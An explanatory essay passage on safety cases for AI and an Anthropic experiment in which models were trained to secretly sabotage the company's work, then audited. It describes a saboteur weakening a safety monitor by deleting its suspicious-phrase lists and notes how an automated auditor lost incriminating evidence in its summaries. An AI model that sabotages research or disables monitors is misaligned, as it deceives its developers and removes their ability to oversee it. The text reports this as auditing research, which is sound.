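
A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power stations and railways. For an AI system, developers might argue that it can't cause a certain harm, that other safeguards would stop it, or that it won't try. A team could seldom argue that a program with human-level intelligence is incapable of the harm, and showing that the program won't try requires evidence about its aims.

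Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* makes an argument of this kind about the danger that a model could secretly sabotage the next generation of models. A model could have the opportunity because the company uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess new models. The report cites the company's pre-release audits as evidence that current models are unlikely to do this. The auditors mainly check a model's behaviour for signs of bad aims, and they don't have to explain everything the model has learned.

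In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such an audit would detect a real saboteur. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. Its repair was to remove the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor searched for.

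An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, starting from around 700 different instructions. A human auditor had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur a probability above 97 per cent of trying to sabotage the company, and gave each harmless model a probability below 50 per cent.

The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three. It usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The harmless models in the experiment also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The human auditor succeeded by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

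Treutlein and colleagues also made the test easy by not training the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. They recommend harder versions in which the sabotage is subtle, or the models conceal their aims or notice when someone is testing them. A team with a brain-like program could plant aims in copies of it and give auditors the same task. The team would also have to let those copies keep learning for some months and then repeat the audit, because the first result might no longer apply.
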